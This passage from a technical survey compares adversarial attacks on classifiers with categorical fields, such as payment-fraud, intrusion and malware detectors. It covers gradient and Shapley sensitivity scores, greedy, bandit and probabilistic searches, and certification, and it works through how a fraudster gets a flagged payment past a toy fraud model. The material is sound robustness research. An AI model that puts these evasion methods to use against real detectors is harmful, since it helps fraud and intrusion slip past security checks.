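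The correction can change a ranking. Over all 18 possible payments, the average over replacements is 0.44 for the country, 0.44 for the device and 0.33 for the channel. Drawing from all of a field's values, including the old one, multiplies the country and channel figures by 2/3 and the device figure by 1/2, which gives 0.30 for the country and 0.22 for both the device and the channel. The device was tied with the country and is now tied with the channel. When two papers report influences for fields with different numbers of values, a reader has to check whether both allow the old value to be drawn again.

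### Gradients over relaxed indicators

With white-box access, a tester can estimate the sensitivities without trying each replacement. Bao and colleagues let each entry in the one-hot list take any value from 0 to 1. They compute the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to these entries and rank the fields by its magnitude. One gradient computation covers every entry, so it replaces the 22,040 queries for a network report.

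Switching a field moves the 1 from the old value's position to the new one's, so the gradient's estimate of the effect is

(gradient at the new value) − (gradient at the old value).

The payment classifier's gradient is its list of points, so the estimate for a switch from far to home is 0 − 3 = −3, which is exactly right. The estimate is also exact for any other classifier that only adds up points.

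Ranking fields by gradient magnitude loses part of this information. Even for a payment from home, the country field has the largest gradient, at the position for "far", although changing the country cannot lower that payment's total. The magnitude also depends on arbitrary choices in how the classifier is written. If the bank gave known devices 10 points and new ones 12, and flagged payments at 14 instead of 4, all 18 decisions would stay the same. The device field would have by far the largest gradient, but the difference between its two positions would still be 2. Differences are therefore safer than magnitudes for records with one value per field.

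For a nonlinear classifier, the estimate has an error that depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes. Bao and colleagues assume that this error is at most *M*/2 times the squared length of the step, for some number *M*. A switch has a squared length of 2, so the error is at most *M*. If the estimated drop is 3 and *M* is 1, the true drop lies between 2 and 4. In practice, *M* is unknown for a neural network, and measuring it over all the real switches would require the queries that the gradient was meant to save.

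Bao and colleagues use this assumption to prove an upper bound on the effect of changing several fields. The bound is the larger of two expressions: the length of the gradient at the changed positions plus a curvature term, and the square of that length divided by twice a lower limit on the curvature. For a classifier that only adds up points, the lower limit is zero and the second expression is infinite, so the bound is uninformative even though the gradient is exact. A low bound shows that a field has little effect, but a field with a high bound may also have little effect, so the theorem is better for justifying which fields to ignore than which to attack.

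Gradients fail most plainly under saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes as the flattening of a model's output around the input. Suppose the payment classifier reports its risk as the total or 4, whichever is smaller. This cap does not change its decisions. At (far, new, app), the total is 5, and a slight change in any position leaves it above 4, so the gradient is zero. Yet switching to a known device lowers the reported risk from 4 to 3 and lets the payment pass.

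Probabilities cause a milder form of the same problem. If the classifier turned the total into a probability of fraud with the standard logistic curve, centred on 3.5, then (far, new, phone) would get 0.97. Changing the country from far to home would lower this by 0.35, to 0.62, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.09. Within one record, the curve scales the gradient for every field by the same factor, so the order of the fields doesn't change. In an average over many records, however, the records that the classifier is most sure about contribute very little. Using the margin before it is converted to a probability removes this particular distortion.

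Curvature can also make an irrelevant field look important. Suppose a network's score contains the term 4*b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the indicator for a category. The term is zero when *b* is 0 or 1, so adding the category has no effect, but the gradient at *b* = 0 is 4. Training on real records does not discourage this behaviour, because *b* is always 0 or 1 in those records.

A gradient is therefore most useful for shortlisting fields, which a tester can then check with real replacements. Bao and colleagues' attack works this way. It needed far fewer queries than a version that picked fields at random, which suggests that the shortlists were usually good.

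### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Two popular methods divide the credit for a classifier's output among a record's fields. Both compare the record with a baseline, such as a typical or neutral record. In both, the fields' shares add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the record and the baseline, a property called completeness.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy for saturation. Instead of computing the gradient only at the record, they average it along the straight line from the baseline *x′* to the record *x*. The share of input position *j* is

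(*x*_j − *x′*_j) × the average of ∂*f*/∂*x*_j along the line.

For the classifier that caps its risk at 4, we compare the payment (far, new, app) with the baseline (home, known, app). Along the line from baseline to payment, the uncapped total rises steadily from 0 to 5 and reaches the cap four fifths of the way. The scores are therefore 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 for the country, 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for the device and 0 for the channel. They add up to 4, as completeness requires, whereas the ordinary gradient at the payment was zero for every field. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough for one record. With categorical fields, however, the line passes through inputs such as half far and half home, which never occur in the training data.

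Shapley values come from the theory of cost sharing and use only real categories. The method starts from the baseline, sets the fields to the record's values one at a time, and credits each field with the resulting change in output. A field's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the capped classifier, if the country is set before the device, the country adds 3 and the device adds the remaining 1. In the opposite order, each adds 2. The Shapley values are 2.5 for the country and 1.5 for the device, which are close to the integrated gradients but not the same.

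With *n* fields there are *n*! orders, so software has to sample them. SHAP, the best-known program for this, also averages over many baseline records, usually from the training data. For small tables, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 100 baseline records and 500 sampled groups of fields, which makes 50,000 combinations for one record. Trying every replacement of a single field often takes far fewer queries. Ten fields with ten values each need 90.

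If a function outputs the smaller of two numbers, 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is 0, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number and Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. They also proposed conditions meant to be satisfied only by integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that later work found counterexamples, and proposes other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfy. All these conditions concern how to divide credit fairly, so they cannot determine which field an attacker should change.

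### What supported a decision and what would change it

Attribution explains why a record's score differs from the baseline's, while sensitivity concerns what would happen if the record changed. A field with no attribution can therefore still change the decision. In the payment classifier, suppose the baseline is the typical payment, (near, known, app), which has 1 point. The flagged payment (near, new, web) has 4. Both methods attribute 2 of the 3 extra points to the device, 1 to the channel and none to the country, which is the same in both payments. Yet a fraudster can get this payment through by changing its country to home. Conversely, when (far, new, phone) is measured from (home, known, app), all three fields have substantial attributions, but changing any single field leaves the payment flagged.

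A field can have a Shapley value of zero even though changing it flips the decision, and this can happen without an awkward baseline. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when two yes-or-no fields have the same value and 0 otherwise. The record is (yes, yes) and the baseline is (no, no). Switching a field from its baseline value to its value in the record changes the output from 1 to 0 if that field is switched first, and from 0 to 1 if it is switched second. These changes average to zero for each field, although changing either field alone in the record flips the decision.

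Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general limit on attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity requires that when a classifier adds up separate effects for each field, a field's attribution depends on that field alone. With any such method, a user who guesses from a field's attribution whether the model's output would respond to a change in that field near the record cannot reliably do better than a coin toss. This holds when the model could be any of a rich class, such as neural networks of reasonable size.

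The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the record fixed and changes its behaviour further away, towards the baseline. This can produce any attribution for the field, so the attribution gives no information about the behaviour near the record. Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for continuous inputs and note that it extends to discrete ones with more than a few values. The construction doesn't work for a field with only two values, but attribution can still fail there, as the example of the two matching fields shows.

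Their experiments are consistent with the theorem. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether attributions predicted the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because the networks there were simple. The tests covered only non-categorical features, so they are indirect evidence for categorical data.

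Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly instead. This takes many queries for continuous features, which have infinitely many values to try. In one example with ten features, they need about 20,000 queries to detect more than 90% of the cases in which the model is sensitive. With *n* categorical fields that each take *m* values, an input has only *n*(*m* − 1) single replacements, and trying them all shows exactly how the model responds to changing any one field.

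In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) tested two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, on records with categorical fields. LIME fits a simple additive model to the classifier's outputs around a record and uses the model's coefficients as scores. They call a field's value necessary for a decision if changing it alone would change the decision, and sufficient if the decision would stay the same however the other fields changed. Sensitivity measures necessity, but they argue that attribution methods tend to capture sufficiency more than necessity.

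In one test on 200 records from each of three income and credit data sets, a search program tried to change the classifier's decision by altering only one highly ranked field. On a German credit data set with 20 fields, altering one of the top three fields succeeded less than half of the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Altering the 17 other fields together almost always succeeded, but 17 fields give the search far more freedom than one. Across the data sets, fields with higher attributions tended to be more necessary, with one exception. An attribution can therefore give a fair hint of sensitivity on ordinary data but still be a poor guide to any one decision.

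The number of values a field has can also limit its score under their measure. They asked the search for up to eight different altered records and scored the share that it found. A field with two values has only one alternative, so its score cannot exceed 1/8 when they ask for eight. This helps explain why the seven-level loan grade in their third data set looked almost perfectly necessary when they asked for one altered record and less so when they asked for more. The figure for one altered record is the relevant one for judging whether an attacker could use a field.

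The methods disagreed more as the number of fields grew. On hospital admission records, which have more than 200 fields, LIME gave the highest scores to the patients' complaints, and SHAP gave them to demographic fields. Another method looks at altered records that receive a different decision and counts how often each field was changed. It ranked triage measurements first. Changing only the field that LIME ranked third flipped more decisions than changing only the field it ranked first.

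### Sensitivity and drifting explanations in security classifiers

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) combine gradients with attributions in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*. They trained small neural networks to recognise phishing sites from 30 features and malicious network traffic from 42, and computed two numbers for each feature. Gradient sensitivity is the average magnitude of the gradient of the loss (the error measure that training minimises) with respect to that feature. SHAP drift is the average absolute change in the feature's SHAP value when an attack alters the record.

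Their attacks limit the L∞ distance, so they can change every feature at once, but none by more than ε, which ranged from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. This limit is too small to switch a category. A 0/1 feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so switching it changes it by at least 2 standard deviations, more than six times the largest ε. The results therefore cover only small numerical changes, even for features that represent yes-or-no properties of a website.

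On the phishing data, the gradients were largest for features describing insecure forms, dashes in the address and mismatched domain names. SHAP drift was largest for features describing redirects and resources from other sites. Rajhans and Khawarey name different features for each ranking and report no correlation, but they write that the two rankings overlap and that robustness and explanations therefore fail together. Some connection would exist in any case, because SHAP values add up to the output minus a fixed baseline, so an attack that changes the output must change their sum by the same amount.

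The gradient measure gives more weight to records that the classifier already gets wrong, which an attacker has no reason to change. With two labels, the usual loss weights each record's gradient by one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If that probability is 97%, the weight is 0.03. If it is 10%, the classifier has mislabelled the record and the weight is 0.9. Rajhans and Khawarey average over a random sample of test records, and their traffic classifier mislabelled about 26% of its test data, so these errors could contribute a large part of the average.

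The attack results also warrant caution. A single-step attack lowered the phishing classifier's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.30 at the highest limit, while a supposedly stronger ten-step attack lowered it only to 0.72. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to the scaling of the features and the way the attack stays within its limit. A simpler explanation is that each step was 0.01, so the ten-step attack could move a feature by only 0.1 from its starting point, even when the limit was 0.3.

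The study also trained new classifiers on attacked records and measured accuracy averaged over all the limits. For network traffic, this average was 0.92 under the stronger attack, compared with 0.73 without any attack, which is possible only if the attack made the classifier more accurate. The study therefore offers little evidence about which categorical fields are sensitive, though it is a useful example of how to set up the two measures.

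### Comparing the scores

A tester who can run *n*(*m* − 1) queries per record has little reason to estimate the effect of single changes any other way. Gradients are worthwhile when there are too many fields or values to test every change, and attributions are worthwhile for explaining a past decision. The figures below are per record.

| Score | Access needed | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
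| Label changes, best replacement | Labels | *n*(*m* − 1) queries | Fields that matter only jointly; how close a failed change came |
| Largest drop in margin | Scores | *n*(*m* − 1) queries | Whether the drop is enough to flip the decision |
| Average over replacements | Labels or scores | *n*(*m* − 1) queries, fewer with sampling | A rare replacement that works very well |
| Gradient over relaxed indicators | Parameters, and a model with gradients | One gradient computation | Saturation and curvature |
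| Integrated gradients | Parameters, a model with gradients and a baseline | 20 to 300 gradient computations | Fields whose value matches the baseline |
| Shapley values | Scores and one or more baselines | *n* queries for each sampled order and baseline | Effects that cancel out between orders |
| SHAP drift | Scores, baselines and an attack | The attack and two sets of Shapley values | Any change that the chosen attack does not make |

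## Finding a small set of changes that flips a decision

The payment (far, new, phone) gets past the bank only if at least two fields change, and any two are enough. Changing the payment to home and a known device leaves 2 of its 7 points, home and the app also leave 2, and a known device and the app leave 3.

An attacker who sees only labels gets "flag" for all five single changes. He learns that he must change at least two fields, but not which ones, so he has to guess among the eight payments that differ from his in two fields. Six of those pass, so he would soon succeed. A network report has about 231 million alternatives at distance 2, and if only a few of them work, guessing could take a very long time. An attacker who also sees scores learns from the same five queries that changing the country removes up to 3 points and changing either of the other two fields removes up to 2, so changing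 two fields will probably remove the 4 points he needs.

### Greedy search

Greedy search changes one field at a time. In each round it keeps the changes already made, tries every possible change to one more field, and adds the one that lowers the margin most. It stops when the margin is negative or the budget is used up. For (far, new, phone), the first round takes five queries and changes the country to home, which leaves a margin of 0.5. The second round tries a known device, the app and the web. Either the known device or the app brings the margin to −1.5, so the payment passes after eight queries instead of the 17 needed to try every combination.

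The reduction in queries is much greater for larger records. Five rounds on a network report take at most 1,102 × (20 + 19 + 18 + 17 + 16) = 99,180 queries, while the same budget allows 2.5 × 10^19 altered reports.

Bao and colleagues and Orsini and colleagues both test a more thorough version called forward stepwise greedy search, or FSGS. It tries each new field together with every subset of the fields it has already selected, so it can drop an earlier change that has become unnecessary. After *t* rounds there are 2^*t* subsets, which brings the total for *n* fields with *m* values to

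Σ (*n* − *t*) × *m* × 2^*t*, summed over the rounds, starting from *t* = 0.

The formula gives 22,060 queries for one round on a network report, 63,974 for two and 575,766 for five. FSGS stops at the first flip, so it averaged only about 37,000 queries per success. If it finishes every round it starts, at least 64% of the successful searches must have stopped after a single change.

### What the submodularity ratio guarantees

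Greedy search judges fields by what each adds on its own, so it works well when single gains predict joint gains. The submodularity ratio measures how well they do. Let *G*(*S*) be the largest drop in the margin that an attacker can get by changing only fields in the set *S*. Suppose he has already changed the fields in a set *L* and is considering the fields in *S* as well. The ratio compares adding them separately with adding them together:

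[Σ (*G*(*L* ∪ {*j*}) − *G*(*L*)), summed over *j* in *S*] / [*G*(*L* ∪ *S*) − *G*(*L*)].

The submodularity ratio γ is the smallest value of this fraction over all the sets *L* and *S* that the budget allows. If the effects of the fields add up, as in the payment classifier, γ is 1. If fields reinforce each other, γ is below 1. If fields overlap, changing them together gains less than the sum of their separate gains. This does not hurt greedy search, and γ is usually capped at 1.

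A short argument turns γ into a guarantee. Suppose the best set of *k* fields achieves a drop of *G**, and greedy search has so far achieved less. Adding the whole of the best set to the current changes would close the gap. The separate gains of its *k* fields therefore sum to at least γ times the gap, so one of them gains at least γ/*k* of it, and greedy search picks a field at least that good. Each round leaves at most 1 − γ/*k* of the gap. After *k* rounds at most (1 − γ/*k*)^*k* is left, which is never more than *e*^−γ, so greedy search achieves at least

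(1 − *e*^−γ) × *G**.

This is 63% of the best drop when γ is 1, 39% when it is 0.5 and less than 10% when it is 0.1. The argument depends on the search being able to revise its earlier choices. FSGS can do this for yes-or-no fields, because its subsets cover every combination of keeping and undoing earlier changes. For fields with many values, its query count is only enough to vary the value of the new field.

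FSGS is guaranteed to achieve a share of the best possible drop in the margin, but it may still fail to flip the label, because 63% of a drop that only just exceeds the margin is not enough. Orsini and colleagues describe their assessment as provably accurate. On their scale, a correctly classified record has a margin of at most 1, and under their theorem FSGS may stop with a margin of 0.37 left, even when γ is 1 and the best attack reaches the point of flipping.

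Greedy search can also fall far short of the best result. Suppose the budget is 2 and three changes are available. Change a lowers the margin by 1. Changes b and c do nothing alone but lower it by 5 together. Greedy search takes a in the first round, finds that neither b nor c adds anything in the second, and ends with a drop of 1, when b and c would have given 5. The separate gains of b and c sum to 0, so γ is 0/5 = 0 and the guarantee gives no useful bound. With a larger budget, the search might choose b when no remaining change helps, and then discover c. But in a record with thousands of fields, b would be one of thousands of changes that seem useless, so the search would be unlikely to choose it.

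Such pairs arise when either of two conditions is enough for the classifier's decision. They can also come from the way a classifier reports its score. When the payment classifier caps its reported risk at 4, every single change to (far, new, phone) leaves the reported risk at 4, while two suitable changes bring it to 2 or 3. The cap lowers γ from 1 to 0 without changing any decisions. In the extreme case where the attacker sees only labels, and a flip counts as a gain of 1 and anything else as 0, γ is 0 for every record that needs more than one change. The ratio therefore depends on the output the attacker sees as well as on the decisions.

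Computing γ exactly would mean trying the combinations that greedy search is supposed to avoid. Earlier proofs got around this by requiring a classifier with no negative parameters, for which gains can only shrink as changes accumulate. Bao and colleagues and Orsini and colleagues reject that condition as unrealistic and instead derive lower bounds from the gradient and the curvature. For a score that curves upwards, their bound is

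γ ≥ (*g* + *c*ζ/2) / (*g* + *C*ζ/2),

where ζ is the number of changes, *g* is the length of the gradient at the changed positions, and the curvature lies between *c* and *C*. With *g* = 3, ζ = 2, *c* = 0 and *C* = 1, the bound is 0.75. With *C* = 10 it falls to 0.23. For the pair b and c, the gradient is zero and so is the bound. The theorem therefore promises most for classifiers that nearly add up points, where greedy search would have done well anyway.

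### How often fields act together

Experiments give a better idea of how much these joint effects matter. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) tests attacks on classifiers of network reports, news texts and gene fragments. Each gene fragment has 60 positions, each with five possible values. Two of the attacks start by trying every change to a single field, then select the fields with the largest effects, up to the budget. One attack then sets the values of these fields greedily, one field at a time, while the other tries every combination of values. Any difference between their results comes from combinations that the greedy attack misses. The table gives the percentage of records flipped, with a dash where the search took more than 10 hours.

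| Budget | Reports, greedy | Reports, all combinations | News, greedy | News, all combinations | Genes, greedy | Genes, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 66 | 41 | 41 | 72 | 72 |
| 2 | 71 | 81 | 61 | 67 | 74 | 79 |
| 3 | 79 | – | 66 | 76 | 78 | 87 |
| 4 | 85 | – | 74 | 83 | 81 | 90 |
| 5 | 91 | – | 87 | – | 84 | 93 |

Many records, including about two thirds of the network reports, have a minimum adversarial distance of 1, so joint effects don't matter for them. But at budgets of 2 or more, trying every combination of the same fields flips 5 to 10 percentage points more of the records. The true gap may be wider, because both attacks select fields by their separate effects and so would never select a pair such as b and c.

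Even at a budget of 1, these searches missed some flips. They flipped 41% of the news texts, while a third attack, described below, flipped 46%. Trying every single change and checking the label would have found every flip possible at this budget. The searches probably missed some because they keep the change that raises the loss most, which is the one that leaves the correct label with the lowest probability. With more than two labels, this can be the wrong choice. Suppose one change leaves the correct label at 0.40 and two others at 0.30 each, and another change leaves them at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The search keeps the first change, although only the second flips the decision. Searching by the margin would avoid this mistake.

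### Using gradients to choose candidates

Most of greedy search's queries test fields that turn out to be useless. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) introduces OMPGS, an attack that uses gradient scores to reduce the number of queries. It is named after orthogonal matching pursuit, a method that builds a solution from a few components, picking the most promising one at each step. In every round, OMPGS computes the gradient over the relaxed one-hot list, keeps the *L* fields with the largest gradient magnitudes, and runs the greedy step only on those. Because it recomputes the gradient each round, the shortlist can reflect changes already made. However, it still tests subsets of the earlier changes, so the number of tests roughly doubles with each round.

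*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes two methods. Greedy Attack, the greedy method in the table above, ranks the fields only once. According to Xu and colleagues, it needs about *nm* queries for the ranking and another *m* for each field it changes, or 27,575 for a network report with a budget of 5. Ranking once avoids the doubling, but the ranking cannot account for a field that becomes valuable only after another has changed. Gumbel Attack trains a second model to propose changes, so the attacker does not need a new search for every record. T-LARA (2026) uses a language model to propose changes.

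Shortlisting fields by gradient is much faster but misses some flips. When Xu and colleagues ranked fields by gradient instead of by trying real changes, the average time on network reports fell from 35 seconds to 2, but the share of reports flipped with a budget of one change fell from 66% to 42%. In more than a third of the cases that the slower search solved with one change, the gradient ranked the wrong field first. The gap was smaller, 81% to 75%, when the search used two fields and tried every combination of their values. Gradients often rank a useful field near the top but not first, so a tester should keep more candidates than the budget requires.

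### Treating fields as slot machines

FEAT, the 2023 attack by Bao and colleagues, treats the choice of which fields to change as a multi-armed bandit problem, so it doesn't need to test subsets. In that problem, a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts must divide his plays between machines that have paid well and machines he has hardly tried. In FEAT, each candidate field is a machine and changing it is a play. The reward is the highest score of a wrong label after the change, minus the original score of the correct label, plus 1 to keep it from being negative.

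The attack first uses gradients to shortlist *L* fields and tries changing each of them once. For the next few rounds, it picks the field with the highest value of

average reward + √(α × variance × ln *t* / *t*_l) + ln *t* / *t*_l,

where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *t*_l is the number of times it has picked this field. The last two terms favour fields that it has rarely tried, and a larger α makes it explore more. FEAT makes the chosen change, continues for a few rounds, and then computes a new shortlist and starts the bandit search again.

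Changing one field can alter the effect of another, whereas most bandit theory assumes that a machine's payout does not drift. The restarts address this problem. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof for this case, but they measured the rewards of the ten most sensitive fields over several successive rounds and found that the standard deviation stayed below 1% of the average.

They compared FEAT with four other attacks and stopped every search after 1,000 seconds. FEAT-B uses the same bandit search as FEAT but chooses candidates at random, and GradAttack is a text attack that selects words by their gradients. Each cell gives the success rate and the average time per record.

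| Attack | Intrusion logs, budget 5 | Malware signatures, budget 14 | Health records, budget 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSGS | 80%, 136 s | 88%, 435 s | 84%, 482 s |
| FEAT-B | 74%, 20 s | 87%, 3.7 s | 94%, 167 s |
| GradAttack | 59%, 21 s | 67%, 3.5 s | 94%, 2.3 s |
| OMPGS | 77%, 2.0 s | 80%, 360 s | 94%, 28 s |
| FEAT | 92%, 0.3 s | 91%, 2.9 s | 94%, 0.4 s |

FEAT is clearly the fastest method, but the time limit restricted FSGS, so it is less clear that FEAT searches better. On the malware data, FSGS made about 213,000 queries in 435 seconds, or about 490,000 per 1,000 seconds. Six rounds on 5,000 fields take about 315,000 queries, and seven take about 635,000. FSGS therefore almost certainly changed at most six signatures in any program, although the budget allowed 14, and it still flipped 88%. FEAT flipped 75% with a budget of 10, 87% with 12 and 91% with 14. FEAT seems to find flips quickly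 by making more changes than necessary, so the number of changes it makes is a poor estimate of the minimum adversarial distance on these data.

Bao and colleagues report that FEAT uses 111 queries on average, which is fewer than their formula implies. The formula is (*Lm* + τ) × *T*, for *T* shortlists with τ bandit rounds each. A single candidate field in a network report has 1,103 values, so the formula gives more than 1,103 queries. Either the attack does not try every value or the count leaves out some of the evaluations.

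The theory behind FEAT adds little to these measurements. Bao and colleagues bound its expected regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best field. For each candidate other than the best, the bound is at least 16 ln *T* after *T* rounds, or about 26 after five. Rewards lie between 0 and 2, so no search can lose more than 10 in five rounds. The comparison also fits this attack poorly, because the attacker needs a set of different fields rather than the same field every round.

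The test of α is more informative. On the intrusion logs with a budget of 5, raising α from 0 to 2 increased the success rate from 81% to 92%, so exploration helped. On the malware data, where all signatures seemed about equally sensitive, the rate at a budget of 10 rose only from 73% to 75%, but the search needed a third as many queries. With α at 0, the attack flipped the decision on 89% of the health records at a budget of 4 but only 84% at a budget of 6. A larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does, so the drop must come from the search, and the 84% understates how many records can be flipped.

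### Assessment from outside

AdvCat, the assessment service proposed by Orsini and colleagues, does not use gradients. It offers FSGS and two searches that need fewer queries. The first, stochastic greedy search, tries only a random selection of the remaining fields in each round. As a result, when γ is 1, it guarantees only 25% of the best drop, compared with 63% for FSGS. The second, a bandit search, changes every field once at the start and then picks fields much as FEAT does, but without a shortlist. It needs about *nm* + *T* queries for *T* rounds.

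In one test, six detectors judged whether short political statements were true, and the attacker could replace up to 10% of the words with paraphrases. Stochastic greedy search reduced the accuracy of all six further than FSGS did, despite its weaker guarantee. Orsini and colleagues write that FSGS generally has the strongest effect, but here the limit of 1,000 seconds per statement probably favoured the faster search. The same detector held up best under all three searches. Its accuracy fell from 61% to 20% under FSGS, 16% under stochastic greedy search and 33% under the bandit search. A fast search may be good enough to compare classifiers even when it understates how much accuracy each of them can lose.

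The detectors were weak even before the attack, with accuracies between 57% and 62% on a binary task. A second test, on longer news articles, let the attacker change up to 35% of the sentences. This limit is a problem because more than 30% of the articles had fewer than three sentences. In a two-sentence article, 35% is less than one sentence, so whether the attacker could change anything depended on how the limit was rounded.

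Relying on one search can make a classifier look more robust than it is. The clearest example is DeepLog, the intrusion detector that predicts the next log entry. On logs from a cluster of servers, it listed the true entry among its nine best guesses 99% of the time. With up to five changes, FSGS reduced this to 0% and stochastic greedy search to 8.5%, but the bandit search only reduced it to 36%. A client who ordered only the bandit search would have concluded that more than a third of the predictions could withstand the attack, even though FSGS found a successful attack on every one of them.

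### Searching over probabilities

The attacks described so far choose fields one at a time. Xu and colleagues' attack, PCAA, instead gives every field a probability for each of its values and adjusts all the probabilities together. It looks for probabilities under which the expected loss is high and the drawn records seldom differ from the original in more fields than the budget allows. Probabilities can change by small amounts, so gradient methods work again. PCAA then draws actual records from the adjusted probabilities.

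Suppose the attack on (far, new, phone) ends with probabilities of 0.9 for home and 0.1 for far, and of 0.9 for a known device and 0.1 for a new one, with the channel left at phone. Then 81% of the payments it draws are (home, known, phone), which has 2 points and passes. If the first few draws fail, the attack draws again.

Counting changed fields gives no useful gradient, so the attack instead adds up −ln(probability of the original value) over all fields and penalises the total when it exceeds a limit ζ. In the example, the total is 2 × 2.3 = 4.6. The total is never smaller than the expected number of changes, here 1.8, so penalising it also helps limit that number. The attack also replaces the random draw of a category with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax. This adds random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities and converts the result into positive numbers that sum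 to 1, usually with one of them close to 1. The loss then has a gradient with respect to the probabilities, which the attack averages over several draws.

This approach can detect joint effects that greedy search misses. In the earlier example, suppose the search makes changes a, b and c with probabilities *p*_a, *p*_b and *p*_c. If the effect of a simply adds to that of the pair, the expected drop in the margin is *p*_a + 5*p*_b*p*_c. Raising *p*_b increases the drop at a rate of 5*p*_c, compared with a rate of 1 for *p*_a. Once *p*_b and *p*_c both pass 0.2, b and c each have a larger gradient than a, even though neither has any effect alone. If both start near zero, however, their gradients are also near zero, and the search can settle on a, just as greedy search does.

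PCAA flipped the labels of 81% of network reports with a budget of 2, 88% with 3, 94% with 4 and 97% with 5. It took between 12 and 15 seconds at every budget, whereas trying every combination in the selected fields took 2,028 seconds at a budget of 2. On gene fragments, which have only five values per position, trying every combination took about 1 second at budgets up to 3, compared with about 3 seconds for PCAA, and flipped almost the same share. Exhaustive search is therefore worth trying first when fields have few values. PCAA also requires a model with gradients. Xu and colleagues ran it with several values of ζ, drew 100 records each time, and counted a success if any of them flipped the label within the budget.

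### What "attackability" measures

Wang and colleagues use "attackability" for a property tied to a classifier's smoothness and its submodularity ratio, γ. They call a classifier with γ close to 1 attackable because greedy search comes close to the best possible attack. Attackability in this sense describes how easy the search is, not how few changes flip a decision.

How well greedy search works on a record doesn't determine how many changes are needed to flip the decision, as two invented classifiers show. The first adds up 20 yes-or-no fields worth one point each, and one record has a margin of 9.5. Here γ is 1 and greedy search makes no mistakes, but the attacker still has to change ten fields. The second is the classifier with changes a, b and c, with a margin of 4.5. Here γ is 0 and greedy search fails at a budget of 2, even though b and c together flip the decision.

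Experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest that the number of changes an attack needs partly reflects how well that attack searches. They tested an ordinary and a constrained version of an LSTM, a neural network that reads sequences. OMPGS needed fewer changes on the constrained version, as their theory predicts. But full greedy search needed only about one change on nearly every model, so the minimum adversarial distance was already close to 1 on the records it flipped, and the constraint had little room to lower it. The constraint probably made the gradient a better guide to which field to change.

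This does not necessarily conflict with the results of Bao and colleagues, whose full greedy search failed on 20% of the network reports even with five changes. The tasks and models were different, and the 1,000-second limit cut off searches whose running time doubles with every round. An average number of changes also measures something different from a success rate. If a single change flips four out of five records and the search fails on the fifth, the average over the successes is 1 and the success rate is 80%. Success rates vary between experiments too. The simpler greedy attack of Xu and colleagues flipped 91% of network reports with a budget of five changes, so some of the reports that FSGS failed to flip may have a flip within five changes.

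## Proving that a record cannot be flipped within the budget

When greedy search fails to flip the decision on a network report with five changes, either no such flip exists or the search missed it. Ruling out a missed flip requires a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted change within a stated budget flips the decision on a given record. *Robust Privacy* (2026) divides certification methods into deterministic ones, which compute limits on the classifier's behavior, and probabilistic ones, which may be wrong with a small probability α that the user chooses.

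A successful attack gives an upper bound on a record's minimum adversarial distance, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack flips a record with four changes and a certificate proves that two or fewer changes cannot flip it, the distance is 3 or 4. A failed attack gives neither bound. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 records correctly, an attack with a budget of two changes flips 300 of these, and certificates prove that 450 of the others cannot be flipped within that budget. Under the best possible attack with the same budget, the classifier would still label between 450 and 600 records correctly. The remaining 150 records were neither flipped nor certified, but a tester who reports only the attack results counts all of them as robust.

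A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance needed to flip a record only if the altered record is valid. Silva and colleagues ran an unmodified HopSkipJumpAttack on network traffic, and it ended on inputs that no connection could produce, so its successes give no upper bound.

### Failed attacks as evidence

How strongly a failed attack suggests that a record cannot be flipped depends on the attack, and implementations of the same attack can differ greatly. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise tests of 102 gradient attacks on nine image classifiers. Their benchmark, AttackBench, allows every attack the same number of queries and plots the classifier's remaining accuracy at each size of change. The lowest accuracy any attack reached at each size forms a reference curve. An attack's "optimality" is how close its own curve is to this reference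 curve.

Cinà and colleagues found that one attack, APGD, had an optimality of 90.9% on a set of small photographs with one software library and 26% with another. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. Someone testing with the weaker version would have judged the same classifiers much more robust.

The reference curve also comes from attacks, so a perfect score means only that no other attack in the collection did better. Attacks alone can't provide a lower bound on the distance, although Cinà and colleagues describe tests that "certify" robustness. Their figures are for images, where gradients work well, and there is little reason to expect attacks on categorical records to be more reliable.

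### Exact search

The simplest certificate comes from testing every change the budget allows. All five single changes to (far, new, phone) leave the payment flagged, so its distance is at least 2. Exhaustive testing works for any classifier and requires only the labels it outputs. But the number of possible altered versions of a network report grows so fast with the budget that a defender could certify a few important reports for two changes but none for five.

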